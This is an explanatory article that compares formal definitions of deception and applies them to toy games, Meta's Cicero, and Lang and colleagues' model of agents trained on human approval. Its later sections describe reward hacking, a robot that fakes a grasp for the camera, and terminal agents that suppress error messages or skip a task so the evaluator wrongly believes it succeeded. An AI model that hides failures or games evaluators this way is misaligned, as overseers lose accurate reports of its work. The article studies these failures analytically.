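# Counterintuitive verdicts of formal deception definitions and what they reveal

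## Formal definitions of deception and the intuitions they are tested against

A formal definition of deception is a set of conditions, exact enough for a proof or a computer program to use, that separates deceptive conduct from conduct that is merely mistaken, secretive or unhelpful. Philosophers have argued about the ordinary concept for centuries, but formal definitions are recent and come from researchers in several fields, who had different aims. Biologists wanted to describe insects that fool predators without thinking, and economists what an informed seller can do to an uninformed buyer. Computer scientists wanted to know whether a program that negotiates or answers questions was deceiving the people it dealt with.

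These definitions all concern a sender and a target, whose beliefs or actions the sender's conduct affects. In signalling games, the target is usually called the receiver. Applying a definition to a case gives a verdict on whether the sender's conduct is deception. A verdict is counterintuitive when it conflicts with what people who know the case and understand the word "deception" would judge for themselves.

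Cicero, a Meta program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy against humans, shows how a formal definition of deception can clash with intuition. Its designers wanted its messages to be largely honest and trained its dialogue on a truthful subset of game records. When Cicero planned to move against the player it was writing to, a filter removed any message that would have revealed the plan. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) apply a definition from causal models of games and find that Cicero deceived its opponents about its intentions. They find that it also deceived them about its identity, because nobody had explicitly told the 82 human players that they were playing against a machine. Some readers will find this obvious, while others will see Cicero as an honest player that kept its plans to itself, as everyone does in Diplomacy.

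### What a formula is for

Starace and colleagues want a definition for sorting research on deceptive systems into four proposed levels of safeguards, which run from ordinary ethics approval to regulatory notification and outside security audits. An evaluator first decides whether the system meets the definition of deception, and if it doesn't, none of the levels applies. The definition therefore has to give different evaluators the same answer and work without access to the system's internals. In an earlier review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% contained no formal definition.

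Regulators also need a definition of deception. Sobel (2019) notes in *Lying and Deception in Games* that consumer agencies enforce rules against deceptive practices without a consistent framework for defining them.

A formal definition can also be used in proofs, and what a proof shows about deception can depend on whether the definition classifies a single case correctly. In a 2010 book, the philosopher Brian Skyrms used his definition to argue, against Kant, that universal deception is possible as an equilibrium, a situation in which no party gains by changing only its own strategy. Fallis and Lewis reply in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that Skyrms's example contains no deception. If they are right, his argument against Kant fails, although the mathematics is correct.

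The last use is training. A program that can compute whether a policy is deceptive can also block deceptive policies while an agent is learning, but any mistake in the definition then directly affects the agent's behaviour.

### The traditional definition

The Oxford English Dictionary defines "deceive" as "to cause to believe what is false". James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) makes the standard objection that this is too broad. The definition would count a white object that looks red in a certain light as a deceiver. It would also count Steffi, who tells Paul that there is a talk on Friday about "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis, so she has caused him to believe something false. She would also be a deceiver if she had got the programme wrong and Paul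 had believed her. Many philosophers say that Steffi misled Paul but did not deceive him, though Mahon lists several who accept that deception can be inadvertent or mistaken.

The usual fix is to require intention. On Mahon's version of the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The philosopher Thomas Carson weakened the last clause to cover cases like the following. Michael has no opinion about the condition of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and the bridge is dangerous. Michael believes neither that his claim is true nor that it is false, and Carson thinks his not believing it is enough for deception. On Carson's definition, which formal work on AI adopted, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one does not believe to be true.

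Philosophers have kept amending the definition, each time by finding a case that the current wording gets wrong. If Andrew operates on Ben's brain to make him believe that there are vampires in England, he has intentionally caused a false belief, yet several authors deny that he has deceived Ben, because he gave Ben no evidence. Others point out that one can deceive a person by making her keep a false belief she would otherwise have lost.

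Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, ran this kind of test on definitions written in modal logic, which adds operators for what an agent believes, intends or communicates. Heidenreich drew up a list of conditions on which most philosophers agree and held each formula against it. Some near misses are instructive. In one definition of lying, by B. O'Neill, the liar intends the listener to believe that the liar believes the statement. Heidenreich faults it because a liar should intend the listener to believe the statement itself. A later formula by C. Sakama and colleagues passes. Writing C for communicates, B for believes and I for intends, with *i* as speaker and *j* as listener, it is:

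C<sub>ij</sub> p ∧ B<sub>i</sub> ¬p ∧ I<sub>i</sub> B<sub>j</sub> p

The speaker communicates p, believes that p is false, and intends the listener to believe p.

The weak point of this procedure is the list of intuitions, because sources disagree about what belongs on it. Heidenreich requires that deception have an addressee. Mahon's entry explicitly does not, and gives a persuasive example. Two men who know that the FBI has tapped their phone can deceive the agents by inventing a pick-up time, although they address only each other. A formula without an addressee therefore fails Heidenreich's test and passes Mahon's, and it is not obvious that the formula is at fault.

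### The causal-game definition

Because beliefs and intentions are hard to find in a machine, the causal-game definition keeps the structure of the traditional one but replaces both with tests of behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) states it for structural causal games. Such a game is a diagram with probabilities attached. It contains chance variables set by nature, decision variables set by the agents, and utility variables that record payoffs. Arrows show which variables influence others and what an agent can observe when it decides. A policy is an agent's rule for deciding based on what it observes. Nature's draw and the agents' policies determine the value of every variable, so one can change a policy or an observation and compute what would have happened instead.

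Under the test of belief, an agent believes a proposition φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. For example, a woman believes it will rain today if she carries an umbrella and would have left it at home had she observed that the day would be dry. The test does not distinguish between her being certain of rain and her thinking it 60% likely. If she carries the umbrella every day regardless of the weather, her belief about rain is unidentifiable from her behaviour, according to the restatement by Starace and colleagues. They call the notion acceptance to distinguish it from belief as a mental state.

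The test of intention is also counterfactual. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome was its reason for choosing its policy over some alternative, usually called the reference policy. To test this, we suppose that the outcome would happen whatever the agent did. If the agent would then be content with the reference policy, it intended the outcome. The result depends on which reference policy we choose.

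With these tests in hand, a sender S deceives a target T about φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

Starace and colleagues observe that the disbelief condition separates deception from persuasion, because a persuader promotes φ while acting as though φ were true.

The traditional definition requires the deceiver to intend the false belief, whereas this one requires S to intend T's decision and only requires the false belief to be present. Suppose a customer has misread the forecast and expects rain. A shopkeeper with no view about the weather cuts the price of an umbrella, and the customer buys it, which he would not have done if he had expected a dry day. The shopkeeper intentionally caused the purchase, since she would not have cut the price if the sale had been guaranteed. The customer's belief is false and the shopkeeper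 does not hold it. All the conditions are met, so as written the definition makes her a deceiver about the weather, though she never mentioned it. She is not a deceiver under the traditional definition, because she did not cause the mistake.

### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows its own type and T does not. S retreats or defends, T sees which, and T then attacks or holds off. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. S gets 2 if T holds off, plus 1 for doing what suits its type, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. The payoffs to S are therefore:

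| | T attacks | T holds off |
|---|---|---|
| Strong S defends | 1 | 3 |
| Strong S retreats | 0 | 2 |
| Weak S defends | 0 | 2 |
| Weak S retreats | 1 | 3 |

It is an equilibrium for S to always defend and for T to attack if and only if S retreats. A weak S that retreated would be attacked and get 1 instead of 2, and a strong S already gets its best payoff. When T sees S defend, S is still strong with probability 0.9, so T earns 0.9 on average by holding off and would earn 0.1 by attacking.

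Now take the cases in which S is weak and go through the conditions.

Let φ be "S is strong". T holds off, as it would if it observed that S was strong, but it would attack if it observed that S was weak. So T believes φ, which is false.

The test for intention compares S's policy of always defending with an honest reference policy, which defends when strong and retreats when weak. Against T's actual policy, always defending gives S an average utility of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, and honesty gives 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If T were guaranteed to hold off whatever S did, always defending would still give 2.9, but honesty would give 3, because a weak S could retreat safely. S would then switch to honesty, so T's holding off was S's reason for always defending, and S therefore caused it intentionally.

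*Disbelief.* S must not believe φ, the proposition that S is strong. The paper mistakenly gives this proposition as "weak". It should be "strong", because condition 3 concerns the same proposition that T wrongly believes.

S therefore deceives T whenever S is weak. When S is strong, it follows the same policy and makes the same move but does not deceive T, because T's belief is then true.

S defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour does not respond to its type. Under the behavioural test of belief, a weak S therefore believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, though it can see that it is weak. This satisfies Carson's clause, which only requires the deceiver to lack the belief that the proposition is true. Mahon's stricter clause requires the deceiver to believe that the proposition is false, so if it were combined with the behavioural test, a weak S would not count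 as deceiving, precisely because it bluffs every time.

Most people will accept this verdict as it stands, since they would call a weak garrison that mans the walls a bluffer. The odd part is that T's beliefs don't change. T gave a 90% chance that S was strong before seeing S defend, and gives the same chance afterward, which is correct. Defending only kept T's confidence where it was, whereas retreating would have destroyed it. The verdict is easiest to defend under the amended traditional definition, which also counts making someone keep a false belief as deception.

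Sahbane and colleagues could automate the check because every step is a computation. Their checker runs through all possible draws of nature and labels a policy deceptive if all the conditions hold in any one of them, so a policy that deceives a tenth of the time counts as deceptive. They then trained agents with a method they call shielding, in which the agent starts from a known honest policy and moves to one with higher reward only if the checker passes it. They compared this with cutting the arrow from S's decision to T's decision during training, so that S has no reason to influence T.

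Both methods produced the honest policy in the war game, while an agent trained without them learned to bluff. In a second game, T bets on a hidden number that S can report, and one time in ten S would earn more from a wrong bet. Shielding again produced honest reports, but cutting the arrow left S with nothing to learn, because S could earn only by influencing T. These are toy results. The games last one step, T's policy never changes, the checker has to try every draw, and someone must supply the honest starting policy. The verdict still matters, because a shielded S loses 0.1 per game on average against the T of the war game, and that loss would have no benefit if the verdict were mistaken.

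### The signalling definition

Skyrms departs further from the traditional definition. He uses sender-receiver games, in which a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who cannot see the state chooses an act. Fallis and Lewis explain why he requires neither belief nor intention. A large bet in poker may raise enough doubt to make an opponent fold without convincing him that the bettor has a strong hand. Insects evolved appearances that mislead their predators but have no intentions about anyone's beliefs, and even bacteria exchange signals. Skyrms wanted a theory that would also apply to insects and bacteria.

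Skyrms defines information only in terms of probabilities. A signal carries information about a state if receiving it changes the probability of that state. The information is misleading if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other. Fallis and Lewis would replace this test with a measure of the overall accuracy of the probabilities. For Skyrms, deception is misleading information that the sender sends systematically and that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. He measures benefit and harm by comparing each party's payoff with what it would have been had the receiver known the true state for certain.

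An example from Fallis and Lewis shows the conditions at work. The females of an imaginary species are either terrestrial or amphibious, with equal probability, and a male who cannot tell which must choose where to mate. The payoffs, with the female's first, are:

| | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial female | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious female | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

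Terrestrial females send signal M1 three-quarters of the time, and amphibious females send it three-eighths of the time. A male who receives M1 therefore raises his probability that the female is terrestrial from 1/2 to 2/3, and his best choice is dry land. If she is in fact amphibious, the signal misleads him, because it lowers his probability of the true state from 1/2 to 1/3. She gets 4 instead of the 0 she would have got had he known her type, and he gets 0 instead of 10. On Skyrms's definition, she has deceived him.

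The benefit condition is meant to exclude accidents, as intention does in the traditional definition. If misleading the receiver benefits the sender, selection will reinforce it, so the receiver's error is not accidental. Fallis and Lewis doubt that Skyrms's comparison, which is with the sender's payoff if the receiver knew everything, secures this. In their example, an amphibious female gains by that comparison when she misleads the receiver with M1. But M1 gives her a payoff of only 4, below her average of 4.5 when amphibious, so under the standard model of evolution in these games she would come to send it less and less. She would do better to send M3, which both types send equally often and which therefore carries no information. It would bring her to the beach and a payoff of 12.

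The signalling definition and the causal-game definition give different verdicts on the war game. Both types of S defend, so T's probability that S is strong stays at 0.9 after T sees S defend. As Fallis and Lewis note, a signal that the sender sends in every state is uninformative and so cannot mislead. The signalling definition's other conditions hold, since a weak S does better than it would if T knew the truth, and T does worse. The verdict is still "not deception" because the definition requires the signal to change T's probabilities from what they were before the signal.

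Sobel chooses a different starting point and gets the opposite answer. In his definition the prior opinion has no special standing. He compares the beliefs that a message induces with the beliefs that another available message would have induced. Message *m* is deceptive in state θ if there is another message *n*, one that leaves θ some chance of being true, such that

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ

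where μ(· | m) stands for the receiver's beliefs after *m*, ρ is some set of beliefs that gives the true state no chance at all, and *p* is less than 1. In words, *m* leaves the receiver with the beliefs that *n* would have produced, diluted with pure error. In the war game T attacks anyone who retreats, so suppose that T takes a retreat as proof of weakness. The beliefs T has on seeing S defend are then one part in ten what a retreat would have taught, and nine parts the false certainty that S is strong. That makes defending deceptive when S is weak.

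The comparison with an available message also means that a sender cannot deceive a receiver who ignores him, however false the receiver's beliefs, because no message would have changed them. Sobel leaves both harm and benefit out of the definition. He separately calls an action damaging if another available action would have led the receiver to decide better, and calls a deception a bluff if it benefits the sender.

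### The functional definition

Under a functional definition, whether a signal is deceptive depends on what it does and who gains from it, not on the sender's state of mind. Skyrms offers one such definition. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes another for AI systems and contrasts it with rival approaches. Looking only for false statements misses anyone who misleads with true ones. Looking for intentions in a language model usually means treating its written reasoning as evidence of them, and nobody is sure that it is. Treating deception as an optimal strategy in a game assumes more rationality than some trained systems have.

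In their version, a sender emits a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and acts. The signal is deceptive if:

1. the action brings the sender an actual or potential gain, short-term or long-term, direct or indirect;
2. the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, under some model of decision-making that may allow for limited rationality;
3. the belief is out of line with what the sender believes, though it need not be false.

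The survey adds a version for long interactions. Deception is sustained if a series of signals keeps the receiver's beliefs away from the truth over time and thereby benefits the sender or could benefit it.

None of the conditions requires harm to the receiver, and the requirement of "potential" gain is easy to meet. To exclude flukes, Chen and colleagues look for a signal that becomes more likely as the gain from it increases and that recurs in similar situations. An experimenter should also be able to show, by intervening, that the signal works through the receiver's belief.

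The third condition gives a surprising verdict on an old example. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry retells, Fascist guards ask the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins but tells the guards he is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, so the guards arrest him and release Ibbieta. Mahon concludes that Ibbieta lied but did not deceive the guards about where Gris was, because what they came to believe was true. On the functional definition he did deceive them, because they acted reasonably on their belief, he gained by it, and the belief conflicted with his own. The survey is not quite consistent here, since its prose summaries describe deception as inducing false beliefs, and on that wording Ibbieta did not deceive the guards.

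The same condition is hard to apply to the war game because it refers to the sender's belief, and Chen and colleagues, who set intention aside, offer no test for belief. The case looks like functional deception, since T reasonably holds off, S gains, and T takes S for strong when S can see that it is weak. But under the test for belief used in causal games, an S that always defends has no identifiable belief about its own type, so there is no sender's belief to compare with T's. A definition that leaves out the sender's intentions can therefore still depend on the sender's beliefs.

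The definitions differ over which of five conditions they impose. (Two further ones, from machine learning, use measurements instead: deceptive inflation looks at how far a policy leads an evaluator to overestimate its performance, and belief misalignment at how far a listener's beliefs end up from the truth.)

| Definition | Intent | Benefit to the sender | False belief | Sender's disbelief | Harm to the target |
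|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, in Carson's form | Yes, to cause the false belief | No | Yes | Yes: does not hold the belief | No |
| Causal-game | Yes, to cause the target's decision; tested by behaviour | No | Yes, tested by behaviour | Yes, tested by behaviour | No |
| Signalling (Skyrms) | No | Yes, compared with a fully informed receiver | No: a probability must move the wrong way | No | Yes, compared with a fully informed receiver |
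| Sobel | No | No | No: beliefs must be further from the truth than another message would leave them | No | No; damage is a separate notion |
| Functional (Chen and colleagues) | No | Yes, actual or potential | No: the belief may be true | Yes: the belief must be out of line with the sender's | No |

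## Reward hacking by an agent that hides its errors

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots without writing down goals for them. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked closer to what they wanted. An algorithm inferred from their choices what to reward, and the robot learned to earn that reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. To fix this, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. OpenAI says such policies "trick the evaluators". The phrase seems natural, although there is no reason to think the robot had any notion of a camera or an audience.

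This is a standard example of reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety testing of language models fails, defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. Reward hacking need not involve deception. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a case at OpenAI in which the program that scored a model's outputs during training gave higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models learned to mention them, OpenAI trained new models on the results, and several models became fixated on creatures. The creatures were visible in the text, so nobody had a false belief about what the models had done. The robot, by contrast, earned its reward because people misread what had happened.

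### What the evaluator sees

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of this kind of misreading in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The model describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trained the robot. Developers now use variants of it to train chatbots.

An agent passes through a sequence of states *s*, which it can observe in full. The sequence has a return G(*s*), the total reward that the human evaluator would give it if she could see all of it. She only sees a sequence of observations *o*, such as a log of messages. From the log she forms a belief about which sequences could have produced it, and she values the log at the average return of those sequences, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. This is the apparent return:

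G<sub>obs</sub>(s) = Σ<sub>s′</sub> B(s′ | o) G(s′)

Here B(s′ | o) is the probability she gives to the sequence s′ after reading the log *o* that *s* produced. When she compares two logs, she usually picks the one with the higher apparent return, and more reliably so when the difference is larger. The standard training algorithm assumes that she saw everything, so it treats her choices as evidence about G when they are evidence about G<sub>obs</sub>. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, the algorithm learns G<sub>obs</sub> from unlimited comparisons, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Training therefore maximises J<sub>obs</sub>(π), the average apparent return of a policy π, instead of the average true return J(π), which the evaluator would want it to maximise.

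The apparent return of a sequence can be too high or too low, which gives two errors:

E<sup>+</sup>(s) = max(0, G<sub>obs</sub>(s) − G(s)), the overestimation error

E<sup>−</sup>(s) = max(0, G(s) − G<sub>obs</sub>(s)), the underestimation error

A bar over the E marks the average over everything that happens under a policy. The definitions compare a policy π with a reference policy π<sub>ref</sub>:

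- π shows **deceptive inflation** if Ē<sup>+</sup>(π) > Ē<sup>+</sup>(π<sub>ref</sub>) and J<sub>obs</sub>(π) > J<sub>obs</sub>(π<sub>ref</sub>). The evaluator overestimates π by more, and π looks better to her.
- π shows **overjustification** if Ē<sup>−</sup>(π) < Ē<sup>−</sup>(π<sub>ref</sub>) and J(π) < J(π<sub>ref</sub>). The evaluator underestimates π by less, but π is really worse.

Overjustification is the less familiar of these failures. Lang and colleagues illustrate it with a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and then discuss what to do next, but spends the whole hour proving that the work was done. The adviser is better informed about that work, but the student is worse off because they never plan the next steps.

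The definition of deceptive inflation builds on an earlier definition of deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. The overestimation error represents the false beliefs, and the rise in apparent return represents the pursuit of that other goal.

### Why training for approval produces one failure or the other

Suppose training finds a policy π that looks best to the evaluator but is not truly best. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each state always produces the same observation, π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to any truly best policy π\* that does not look best.

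The proof is short. No sequence can be both overestimated and underestimated, so E<sup>+</sup>(s) − E<sup>−</sup>(s) always equals G<sub>obs</sub>(s) − G(s). Averaging over a policy gives

Ē<sup>+</sup>(π) − Ē<sup>−</sup>(π) = J<sub>obs</sub>(π) − J(π)

Because π looks better than π\* and is worse,

[J<sub>obs</sub>(π) − J<sub>obs</sub>(π\*)] + [J(π\*) − J(π)] > 0

Regrouping the terms and substituting the averaged identity for each policy gives

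[Ē<sup>+</sup>(π) − Ē<sup>+</sup>(π\*)] + [Ē<sup>−</sup>(π\*) − Ē<sup>−</sup>(π)] > 0

At least one bracket must be positive. If the first is positive, the overestimate has grown and π shows deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, the underestimate has shrunk and π shows overjustification.

Nothing in the argument refers to what the agent wants, believes or knows about the evaluator.

### Installing software

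In the main example, an agent working in a user's terminal has to install drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. The evaluator reads the log. The agent can try to install CUDA normally, and the log will show either success or an error. It can also try to install CUDA with error messages suppressed, so that the log still shows a success but not a failure. Or it can stop after installing the drivers.

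The drivers are worth 1 and a working CUDA is worth 10. A failed attempt costs 5, and it costs an extra *r* if the agent hid the error. Let *p* be the chance that the installation succeeds. Let p<sub>H</sub> be the evaluator's suspicion, when the log shows the drivers and nothing about CUDA, that the agent tried, failed and hid it. Otherwise she assumes that it stopped after the drivers. Lang and colleagues give formulas for the six sensible policies. With *p* = 0.5, p<sub>H</sub> = 0.5 and *r* = 1, and with the same suspicion about an entirely empty log, the formulas give:

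| Policy | True return J | Apparent return J<sub>obs</sub> | Overestimate Ē<sup>+</sup> | Underestimate Ē<sup>−</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Try CUDA without drivers, log errors | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Try CUDA without drivers, hide errors | −6 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Install drivers, then stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Install drivers, try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
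| Install drivers, try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the last row, CUDA installs half the time, and the evaluator can see the return of 11. The other half of the time it fails and the return is 1 − 6 = −5, but the log shows only the drivers. The evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, and that it hid a failure, so she values this log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2. The average apparent return is (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. She overestimates the return by 3 in the half of cases where CUDA fails, so the average overestimate is 1.5.

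The truly best policy logs its errors, but training selects the one that hides them because it scores 4.5 and the logging policy scores 3.5. Compared with the logging policy, the selected policy shows deceptive inflation, a verdict few people would dispute.

Training favours hiding errors over logging them whenever p<sub>H</sub> < 5/(5 + *r*), where p<sub>H</sub> is the evaluator's probability that silence means a hidden failure and *r* is the penalty. With *r* = 1, she has to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure before training stops favouring concealment. A heavier penalty lowers this threshold, to 10% at *r* = 45. But if she never suspects anything, no penalty has any effect, because she never thinks there is anything to penalise.

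The evaluator's suspicion doesn't always help either. If *p* is below 1/3, CUDA is not worth attempting, and the agent should install the drivers and stop. Standard training never selects this policy. Trying CUDA while hiding errors always looks better to the evaluator, because it either leaves the same log as stopping or visibly succeeds. If the evaluator is suspicious enough to deter hiding, training instead selects an overjustifying policy that attempts CUDA and logs any errors, which proves that the agent was not failing in secret.

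### An agent that only skipped a task

In a second example, the agent has to install Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal installation of NumPy only logs errors, so a success is silent. The agent can also ask for a detailed log, which the evaluator would rather not read. Counting from the point at which Python is installed, the paper's formulas imply that NumPy is worth 5, or 4 with the detailed log, and that a failed attempt costs 1. The evaluator is trusting. When the log shows Python and nothing else, she is 90% sure that NumPy is there too. With an even chance of success:

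| Policy | True return J | Apparent return J<sub>obs</sub> | Overestimate Ē<sup>+</sup> | Underestimate Ē<sup>−</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Install NumPy normally | 2 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Install NumPy with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Skipping NumPy looks best, because an attempt might visibly fail, whereas doing nothing leaves a log that the evaluator reads as a probable success. The agent that skips it shows deceptive inflation relative to normal installation. Many people will find this odd, because the agent just installed Python and stopped. It did not suppress a message or make a false statement, and the log is silent because that is how normal logging works.

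The same agent also shows overjustification, which is even odder. An agent that never installs NumPy has no successful installation for the evaluator to underestimate, so its underestimation error falls from 0.25 to 0 while its true return falls from 2 to 0. The definition of overjustification requires the underestimate to shrink, but it doesn't require the agent to have justified anything by giving the evaluator information.

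The CUDA table helps to explain the verdict of deceptive inflation. An agent that installs the drivers and stops has also done the first half of the job and left a log that shows nothing about the rest, but its overestimation error is zero, and the evaluator underestimates it by 3. The agents behave in the same way, but their evaluators interpret the missing information differently. The model allows the evaluator's belief to be any probability distribution, even one that is unreasonable or that the agent didn't cause. An evaluator who is 90% sure that NumPy is installed, when the agent never installs it, is badly wrong about the agent.

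Lang and colleagues show that if the human evaluator knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly from it, J<sub>obs</sub> would equal J for every policy, so no policy could look better on average than it was. They consider this assumption unrealistic and do not use it elsewhere. Still, the result means that this kind of deception can disappear when the target learns to expect it, as some kinds of mimicry do.

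They also ran the two examples as experiments. A simulated evaluator compared every pair of possible sequences, an algorithm learned a reward function from her choices, and a second algorithm found the best policy for that function. In each setting, ten training runs ended with the same policy. They then repeated the experiments with an algorithm that knew what the evaluator could see and what she would infer from it.

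| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's reading of a silent log | Standard training selects | Failure shown | Training that models her beliefs selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 0.5 | 50% sure of a hidden failure | Hide errors | Deceptive inflation | Hide errors |
| CUDA, 0.1 | 90% sure of a hidden failure | Attempt and log errors | Overjustification | Stop after drivers (truly best) |
| NumPy, 0.5 | 90% sure it is installed | Skip NumPy | Both | Install normally (truly best) |
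| NumPy, 0.5 | 10% sure it is installed | Install with a detailed log | Overjustification | Install normally (truly best) |

Modelling the evaluator's beliefs worked in every setting except the first. There, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so the evaluator's choices can't show which behaviour she prefers. The second setting has the same ambiguity, and the researchers attributed the good result there to luck.

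### Bad luck, best policies and the choice of reference

In an example from the paper's appendix, an agent hides something it did not cause. Each episode starts at random in a bad, good or neutral state. From the bad state, the agent can go straight to the neutral state or pass through the good state on the way and collect the reward there. The evaluator recognises the neutral state but can't tell the bad state from the good one.

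Suppose, for illustration, that the bad state is worth −10, the good state 1 and the neutral state 0, and that rewards count half as much one step later. After a bad start, passing through the good state gives −9.5, and the evaluator values it correctly because only one history fits what she sees. Going straight to the neutral state gives −10, but the episode then looks exactly like one that began in the good state. If she thinks the two histories equally likely, she values it at −4.5. So training selects the direct route, and the agent gives up half a point of return to make a bad start look as if it might have been a good one.

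This is deceptive inflation, although only the start was bad and that was due to chance. The verdict is less strange than it seems, because the definition concerns the evaluator's estimate of how things went, and she can be wrong about the effects of luck as well as effort. Similarly, a fund manager who disguises a loss caused by a market crash deceives the investors, even though the crash was not the manager's fault.

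In another case from the appendix, the evaluator overestimates the best policy. There are four outcomes, A to D, which we can value at 10, 6, 2 and 0. The evaluator can't tell A from B, or C from D. Trying for A leads to D half the time, so it is worth 5 on average, and the best choice is B, which the agent can reach reliably. When the evaluator sees A or B, she thinks the two are equally likely, so she values B at 8. Training selects B, as she would want, even though she overestimates its value by 2.

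Whether this agent shows deceptive inflation depends on the reference policy. Lang and colleagues use the truly best policy, which the agent follows, so it can't be deceptive relative to that reference. If the reference is instead the policy that tries for A, the agent shows deceptive inflation, even though it has done the best thing available. The policy that tries for A looks worth 4.5 and has an average overestimate of 0.5, and choosing B raises both figures.

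Another example in the CUDA table is an agent that tries to install CUDA without the drivers, which always fails, and hides the error. The evaluator overestimates its return by 3. The agent shows deceptive inflation relative to one that makes the same attempt and logs the error, because its apparent return is higher (−3 against −5). It does not show deceptive inflation relative to an agent that does nothing, even though it conceals a failure, because both leave an empty log and so have the same apparent return.

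The choice of reference policy therefore needs a justification. The truly best policy is a natural choice for studying how partial observation affects training, but identifying it, or measuring an overestimate, requires knowing the true returns, which the evaluator by assumption can't see. Only someone with a complete description of the environment can apply the definition, so it can be used in a toy example but not by an evaluator on an agent she is supervising.

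### The same agent under the causal-game definition

Neither Lang and colleagues nor Sahbane and colleagues apply the causal-game definition to the agent in the terminal, so this application is new, and another modeller might make some choices differently. The sender is the agent that skips NumPy, and the target is the evaluator, whose decision is which of two logs to prefer. The proposition φ is that NumPy is installed, and the reference policy is normal installation.

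Suppose the evaluator compares the silent log with one that shows a successful installation in tedious detail, and always picks the log she values more. She values the silent log at 4.5 and the detailed log at 4, so she picks the silent log. She would do the same if she had observed that NumPy was installed, because the silent log would then be worth 5 to her. If she had observed that NumPy was missing, the silent log would be worth 0 to her and she would pick the detailed one. By the behavioural test, she therefore believes φ (that NumPy was installed), which is false. This result depends on what the other log shows. If it had shown a failed installation, she would have picked the silent log in every case, and her behaviour would not have revealed a belief.

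To test for intention, suppose the evaluator would give the same approval whatever the agent did. An agent trained only to win approval would then have no reason to prefer skipping to installing NumPy normally. Approval was therefore its reason for skipping, so it intentionally caused the evaluator's decision.

The test assumes that the sender is an agent. Sahbane and colleagues adopt a definition on which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The training process meets this definition because it would have produced a different policy if the evaluator had held different beliefs, but the finished policy does not, because it would keep skipping NumPy even if the evaluator became suspicious. Whether there was any intention therefore depends on whether we count the training as part of the sender.

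The condition that the sender does not believe φ is easy to meet. Like the weak S that always defends in the war game, the agent does the same thing whatever the facts are, so it has no identifiable belief about φ. In Carson's example, Michael also has no opinion about the bridge, but he could have had one, and he talks as if he did. A system with no beliefs about anything would also meet the condition. The condition excludes senders who share the target's mistake, but it does not require the sender to recognize that φ is false. Mahon's stricter version does, so the agent would not be a deceiver under it.

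The agent that hides CUDA errors is in a similar position. Before the installation runs, it decides to discard any error messages, and at that point there is no failure for it to know about.

If we count the training as part of the sender, the causal-game definition and the definition of deceptive inflation agree that the agent that skips NumPy is deceptive. They disagree if we replace the agent with a script that a programmer wrote to install Python and NumPy, forgetting the line for NumPy. The script leaves the same log for the same trusting evaluator, and its returns and errors match the first row of the NumPy table, so it shows deceptive inflation relative to normal installation. Under the causal-game definition it is not a deceiver, because a fixed script would not adapt to anything and so intends nothing. Almost everyone would agree with the causal-game definition here and say that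 the script has a bug.

### Whether optimisation for approval is enough

One response to these verdicts is that an agent really can come to mislead people simply because training rewards what looks good to them. The theorem does not require the agent to have a goal or plan. Its evaluator weighs the possibilities and usually picks the log she thinks is better, which Lang and colleagues describe as an optimistic assumption about people, so the result does not depend on her being foolish. They also construct a case in which no pattern of choices by the evaluator could bring about the best policy, because two outcomes of different value look identical to her and the better one is harder to reach reliably.

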